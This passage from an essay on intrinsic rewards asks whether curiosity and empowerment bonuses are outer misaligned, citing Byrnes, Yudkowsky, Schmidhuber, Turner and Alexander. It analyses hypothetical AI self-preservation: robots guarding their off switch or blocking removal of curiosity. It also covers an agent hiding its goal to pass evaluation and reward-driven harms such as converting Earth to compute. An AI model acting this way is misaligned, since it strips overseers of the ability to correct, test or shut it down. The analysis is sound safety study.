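*ExTra* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which only correct answers can earn a novelty bonus. It adds the bonus after GRPO's division, the placement that failed for Hwang and Hwang at the same weight. Hwang and Hwang needed a bonus strong enough to outweigh a bad reward, whereas *ExTra* has a sound task reward and is designed to keep the bonus from overriding it.

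*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to correct answers, but it measures how surprising they are to a frozen earlier copy of the model. This keeps the target from drifting as the model learns. In the experiments, the bonus helped preserve the model's ability to try an approach and abandon it. But because the frozen copy never updates, an unusual method keeps earning the bonus no matter how often the model uses it.

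## Are curiosity and empowerment rewards outer misalignment?

Designers cap, fade or reshape an intrinsic bonus because it can draw an agent away from its task. Some writers on AI safety go further and treat a curiosity reward as a dangerous objective in its own right. Their argument, worded so that it also covers empowerment, has four premises:

1. Curiosity and empowerment rewards do not refer to the designer's aim.
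2. If an agent pursues them far enough, they conflict with that aim.
3. A capable agent trained on them comes to pursue what they reward.
4. Designers will use them anyway, because they help to make agents capable.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the reward function. They are enough for outer misalignment if they hold for the whole reward that an agent trains on. Premises 3 and 4 affect how much the misalignment matters, because it does little harm if agents never pursue what the reward favours or if nobody builds advanced systems with that reward.

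### Digits of π and an encryption device

Byrnes comes closest to stating the whole argument, in a short passage of *The technical alignment problem* on curiosity and other "dangerous capability-related rewards". A learning algorithm may need inborn curiosity to become powerful, but an AI that wants to satisfy its curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about much more. In Byrnes's example, an AI curious enough about patterns in the digits of π wipes out humanity and covers the Earth in supercomputers to calculate more digits.

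Whether a curiosity reward would favour this plan depends on the reward's formula. To a model that has not yet calculated it, the next digit of π looks like a random choice from ten, so a reward for surprisal gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for every new digit, and the digits never end. Under a reward for learning progress, the AI would gain a lot when it discovered a short program that produces all the digits, and very little afterwards unless it kept finding new patterns. The digits of π in effect pose the same problem as the noisy television, and better measures of novelty would mostly avoid it.

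Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised an objection that also works against a better measure. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes this measure, which rewards an agent for every bit it saves in storing its past observations. Newton's law of gravity is a good discovery by this standard, because one short formula replaces many records of falling objects. The agent gets no reward for staying in a dark room, where it can already compress what it sees, or for watching white noise, which it can never compress.

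In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky recalls hearing Schmidhuber present this drive as the one goal an AI would need, arguing that science and art both compress data. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key would score much higher than science or art.

Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s. Without the key, the stream looks like noise and takes a million bits to store. Once the device reveals its 256-bit key, the agent can store just the key and a note that the message was all 1s. If that takes 1,000 bits, the agent has saved 999,000, and the device can start again with a new key. The device has to choose the key itself, because an agent that knew it in advance could have predicted the stream from the start. This saving is close to the maximum, because an agent cannot save more bits than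 it has received. Studying physics saves far fewer bits for each bit received, since most of what an instrument records is either already predictable or noise.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that people looking for the maximum of their own formula consider only plans that seem sensible to them. Schmidhuber had already ruled out two bad maxima, the dark room and the screen of noise, and this was another.

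But Schmidhuber's paper is more modest than the proposal Yudkowsky describes. Schmidhuber grants that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and recommends curiosity as a help when rewards for those problems are rare. He also openly ignores the possibility that curiosity may be harmful and "kill the cat". The New Atlantis (2009)'s live coverage of his talk at that year's Singularity Summit describes art, music and humour as forms of compression, and mentions no claim that the drive would make an AI moral. The encryption device is a convincing objection to compression progress as an AI's only goal, but a weaker objection to the use that the paper recommends.

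### The step from curiosity to empowerment

Byrnes mentions other capability-related rewards in the heading of his passage, but he discusses only curiosity in the text. Yudkowsky's objection is about compression. Applying the argument to empowerment is therefore an inference, which is stronger for some premises than for others.

The case for premises 1 and 2 is strong, because a robot that maximises its own empowerment keeps the letter and guards the door regardless of what its designer wants. Byrnes says that giving an AI self-preservation as an end in itself is a terrible idea for safety. An empowerment reward comes close to doing that.

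The inference is weakest for premise 4. Byrnes thinks an AI needs no separate drive for empowerment, because a curious agent that can plan will work out that control is useful. Cannell disagrees and regards curiosity and empowerment together as close to a requirement for general AI, but considers them completely unsafe without other drives to constrain them. Cannell therefore comes nearest to arguing against an AI maximising its own empowerment, and would have it maximise everyone else's.

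### Is a bonus a statement of the aim?

People who add a curiosity bonus can agree that the formula leaves out their aim but deny that they misspecified anything, because they never meant the bonus to state that aim. Similarly, a piano teacher can praise a pupil's scales without thinking that scales are the point of learning the piano.

This defence would also excuse two standard examples of a badly written reward. Randløv and Alstrøm did not consider getting closer to the goal to be the purpose of their bicycle task, and Popov's team rewarded grasping a brick only as a step towards stacking it. The learning algorithm receives only the total reward, which does not show which parts the designer valued for their own sake. A bonus is at fault if it makes the best policy for that total a bad one, whatever the designer intended.

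By the same standard, premise 1 establishes very little without premise 2, because a potential-based bonus may also make no reference to the designer's aim, yet it doesn't change the optimal policy.

A better defence comes from optimal-reward theory, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed in 2009 and Jonathan Sorg developed with Singh and Lewis. The theory separates two rewards. The designer's reward scores the results, and the agent's reward is what the agent learns or plans with. The best reward to give an agent is

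the *R* that maximises the expected designer's return of an agent that uses *R*.

This need not be the designer's reward. Suppose the mail robot can plan only two moves ahead. It stands on square 2 of the six-square corridor, with the pigeonhole on square 1 and the office on square 6. If it plans with the designer's reward, it can get 2 points by going left and none by going right, so it goes to the pigeonhole. Now suppose it earns 1 point for every new square and nothing for deliveries. Two moves to the right bring two new squares, while a move to the left brings one and ends the episode. The robot goes right, and keeps going right for the same reason until it reaches the office. This earns it 10 points under the designer's reward, compared with 2 when it plans with that reward.

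Singh and colleagues found something similar by searching over many rewards for a simulated animal. In one simulated world, boxes contained food only in the second half of the animal's life. The best rewards encouraged it to open boxes even while they were empty, so it already had the skill when the food appeared.

The advantage depends on the agent's limits. A robot that can plan four moves ahead finds the office using only the designer's reward, and no other reward could make it do better. Adding the novelty reward could make it do worse. If a side passage of 50 squares led off the corridor, a far-sighted robot would explore all of it before making its delivery, because the delivery ends the episode. Schmidhuber similarly recommends building in curiosity to save computation, and expects that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would discover the uses of curiosity without help.

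Under optimal-reward theory, a reward can therefore be outer misaligned and still be the best one for a particular agent. In the building with the side passage, the novelty reward does not meet Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, which considers only optimal policies, but it may still be the best reward for the robot that the designer has today.

### Would curiosity turn against people?

Elon Musk has argued that a sufficiently curious AI would be safe. When he founded xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious", reasoning that it would favour humanity because people are so interesting. He said Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. His argument in effect denies premise 2.

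In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. Once it had learned what happy people do, it might lose interest in them, as researchers did after building colonies of contented rats. Or it might scan everyone and run simulations instead, which would take fewer resources. Alexander also doubts that the AI would be curious about the same parts of us as we are. If it found fingerprints harder to predict than cooking, it might grow fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

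Like Musk's claim, these are guesses about an AI that does not exist. But much more would have to be true for Musk's claim to hold. People would have to be interesting, letting them live as they like would have to be the most informative thing to do with them, and this would have to stay true however much the AI had already learned. The last condition is unlikely to hold under any reward that shrinks as the AI becomes familiar with what it observes.

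Perhaps the AI could have human curiosity instead of a simple formula for curiosity, but nobody has written down a formula for the human kind. Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* shows how specific human curiosity is. People would tire of playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, even if the pixels had slightly different colours each time, but they do not tire of the laws of physics staying the same. A formula that compares images can easily get this wrong, as it did for the *Pokémon* agent that stayed to watch the water and the flowers.

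The conflict can also arise on a small scale. Byrnes imagines an AI that cares about the person in a burning house and is also curious how people behave when they are on fire. It might well save the person, but its curiosity can only count against doing so, and how much it counts depends on a number that someone chose to speed up learning.

A designer can accept all this and fade out the bonus before the agent pursues it very far. The final reward is then the task reward alone, and premise 2 is false of that reward. This is the best answer to the premise, but it requires the designer to remove the bonus, because novelty will not run out by itself when there are always more digits of π to compute. It also requires a sound task reward, which an agent trained on curiosity alone does not have.

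Schmidhuber describes another arrangement, in which the agent turns to curiosity when there is no external reward or no known way to get more of it. A mail robot built this way would explore only after its round, so exploring wouldn't interfere with its deliveries. But the robot could still harm things the task reward leaves out. If that reward doesn't penalize scratching paint during the round, it won't penalize it during an evening's exploration either, and curiosity now gives the robot a reason to approach painted surfaces.

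### Do agents pursue what their reward favours?

Byrnes's and Yudkowsky's examples both assume an agent that looks for whatever scores highest under the formula. Alex Turner, who led the first work on the power-seeking theorems, rejects this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If an agent earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the routines that recognise trash, seek it and put it away. Turner does not expect the agent to value the reward signal above all else, and he thinks it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is.

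A curiosity reward would then strengthen whatever the mail robot was doing when it met something new, such as opening doors or turning towards unfamiliar sounds. A robot with these habits need not care about prediction error. It would have no reason to build an encryption device, because it has never had one and so has never received reward from one.

Part of premise 3 holds even if Turner is right. The premise requires an agent to pursue what the reward favours, not the reward signal, and a robot that opens every door is pursuing novelty in a modest way. Turner's argument casts doubt on the step from such habits to plans that the agent has never tried, which both of the famous examples need. The experiments do not settle the matter, because their results fit Turner's account and the opposite one equally well. The agent in the maze could change the channel on the television during training,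 and the *Pong* player discovered long rallies by playing.

Turner's critics have two main replies. A comment in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that meta-learning makes the thesis fail even for simple training methods, which only make rewarded actions more likely. When the tasks vary enough, training can produce a network that does its own learning within each task. For example, the agent that faced two levers in an unknown order had to learn to prefer whichever lever gave reward. Such an agent can pursue a source of reward it never encountered in training, if it can observe the reward.

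The other reply is that some agents calculate the reward instead of learning from it. The agents that built staircases and bridged lava used the empowerment formula as their decision rule. Turner's objection is about what training produces, so it does not apply to them, and premise 3 is true by construction for agents of this design. On this point the argument is stronger for empowerment than for curiosity, since the curious agents in games were trained policies. The brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind is somewhere between the two, because it compares plans, as the staircase builders did, but rates them with a value function learned from past rewards.

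De Font Reaulx's 2026 slides on what reward corresponds to in people describe the underlying difficulty. Theorists want reward to be both a signal simple enough to be inborn, which updates what the learner does, and the thing the learner is trying to achieve. One quantity may not be able to do both. Prediction error is an excellent candidate for the first role, but it is much less obvious that anyone wants it.

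If premise 3 fails, the agent may still be unsafe. Alexander imagines that xAI rewards every action that looks curious and punishes every action that does not. The AI uncovers Mayan cities, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But it might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the fault is no longer in the reward, though the damage is about the same.

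xAI's later experience offers some indirect support for this worry. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, recounts what happened when the company instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The supplement concludes that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI. But this was a written instruction to a language model, and it says little about what a curiosity reward would do.

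### Will advanced AI need curiosity?

Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) explains why designers might have to use a curiosity reward. An AI that starts out knowing nothing cannot work out that information would be useful, so something has to push it to explore. Once it understands the world, it no longer needs the push. If it is trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it will look for new information because that helps with solar cells. Byrnes compares thinking that it would still need inborn curiosity to thinking that a chess program needs an inborn drive to protect its queen, when AlphaZero learned to play superbly without one.

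The two kinds of curiosity lead to different behaviour. A mail robot that seeks information only to help with its deliveries will learn the keypad code but ignore the million serial numbers in the basement.

Designers could therefore switch the curiosity reward off once the AI is competent. Byrnes expects in *The technical alignment problem* that this would eventually make the AI more capable as well as safer, so he ranks curiosity below other alignment problems, for which there is no plan. But Byrnes worries about the timing, because designers may have to find the right moment by trial and error, using AIs that might be trying to deceive their testers and escape.

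Suppose the mail robot needs 40,000 steps of curiosity to learn the layout of its building, and after 60,000 steps it can plan well enough to stop its designer from removing the curiosity. Any cut-off between the two would work, but the designer knows neither number. Designers normally choose a cut-off by training several robots with different ones and comparing the results. A robot that loses its curiosity at 30,000 steps gets lost, which does little harm. A robot due to lose it at 70,000 steps can prevent the removal, and if it hides its goal, it will appear to be the best robot in the comparison.

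Byrnes describes this as a handoff between two reasons for thinking an AI is safe. At first, the AI has poor motives but is too incompetent to stop people from changing them. Later, it could resist, so it must be willing to let people correct it. Developers would have to remove a curiosity reward before the AI became able to resist, unless it was already willing to be corrected.

Turner's objection makes the extreme examples less likely, but it also makes switching off the reward less effective. If reward works by building habits, those habits remain after the reward is removed. A robot that has learned to open every door may go on opening them until the task reward has trained it to stop.

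Curiosity alone may not produce a capable AI. Byrnes points out that it has no direction, so an AI might spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a simple procedure that updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours, and its patterns never stop getting more complicated. Byrnes expects that designers will need to add a second drive, to pay attention to people, language or technology. Cannell thinks empowerment would avoid this problem, because patterns in an AI's head give it no influence over anything. Either way, the pressure to build capable systems pushes designers to direct curiosity at the human world, but not to make the AI care about the people in it.

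Premise 4 is weakest for systems built mainly by imitation, such as language models. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of keypads does not need a reward for pressing keys to learn what they do. Curiosity bonuses have helped such models in later training on mathematics, but they added to abilities the models already had. The premise is about agents that learn mostly from reward, so it is no more certain than the forecast that developers will build advanced AI that way.

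Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue in *Position* (2026) that the bottleneck for open-ended intelligence is knowing in advance which tasks or data will lead to progress. If they are right, developers will want AI that has a good sense of what is interesting, which is one reason to expect continued interest in curiosity. But an AI can judge what is interesting without being rewarded for finding it. For example, a research assistant could rank questions by their promise and then work on the one its user picked.

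### Compared with the boat and the brick

Curiosity and empowerment rewards differ from the best-known cases of specification gaming in whether the designer was surprised, whether the designer intended the reward as final, and whether changing the reward would fix the problem. Even so, they often appear alongside those cases as examples of the same fault.

| Case | Did it surprise the designer? | Did the designer intend the reward as final? | Would editing the reward cure it? |
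|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles for points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flipped Lego brick | Yes | No, it was a step towards stacking | Yes |
| Agent that watches television | No, the researchers set out to provoke it | No, it was a bonus | Yes, if the aim is exploration |
| AI that covers the Earth in computers (imagined) | No, Byrnes predicts it | No | Only by removing or restraining curiosity |
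| Robot that guards its off switch (imagined) | No, it follows from the formula | Depends on the use | Only by removing or restraining empowerment |

Outer misalignment does not depend on whether the designer expected the failure, but expecting it affects how easily the designer can prevent the harm. OpenAI did not expect its boat to circle, but the researchers who developed curiosity and empowerment rewards have warned designers who use them. Those designers can foresee the general kind of failure, though the encryption device shows that its particular form can still surprise the person who knows the formula best.

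The classic cases of misspecified rewards include both final and intermediate rewards. The boat's score was its whole reward, while the brick's reward was for an intermediate step, and people rightly call both misspecified. A curiosity bonus being temporary is a good reason to expect less harm from it, but not a reason to categorize it differently while the agent is training on it.

The largest difference is in how the reward can be fixed. Byrnes suggests adding waypoints to the boat's reward, or deleting the targets from the game, and either change would leave a reward for racing. If a designer penalised calculating π, the AI would still have a reward for novelty and would turn to some other endless sequence. Yudkowsky illustrates this pattern with an AI meant to make people smile. Its programmers forbid it to give anyone heroin, so it looks for a way to make people's brains produce their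 own opiates. Such patches fail because the formula leaves out the designer's aim, which a list of exceptions can't supply.

In one respect, however, the curious agent is easier to fix than the boat. If its designer already has a sound task reward, they can set the weight on curiosity to zero. The boat's designer has to find a reward that works for racing, because the boat learns nothing without a reward.

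An empowered robot might not allow the equivalent change, depending on how far ahead it looks. A robot that compares only the next few states, as the staircase builders did, would have no reason to object, because it could still reach all the same squares with a new reward. A robot that adds up its empowerment over many years would object, because the new reward would make it start giving its letters away. Both would resist being switched off. Designers usually turn an agent off before changing its reward, but here they would do better to change the reward first.
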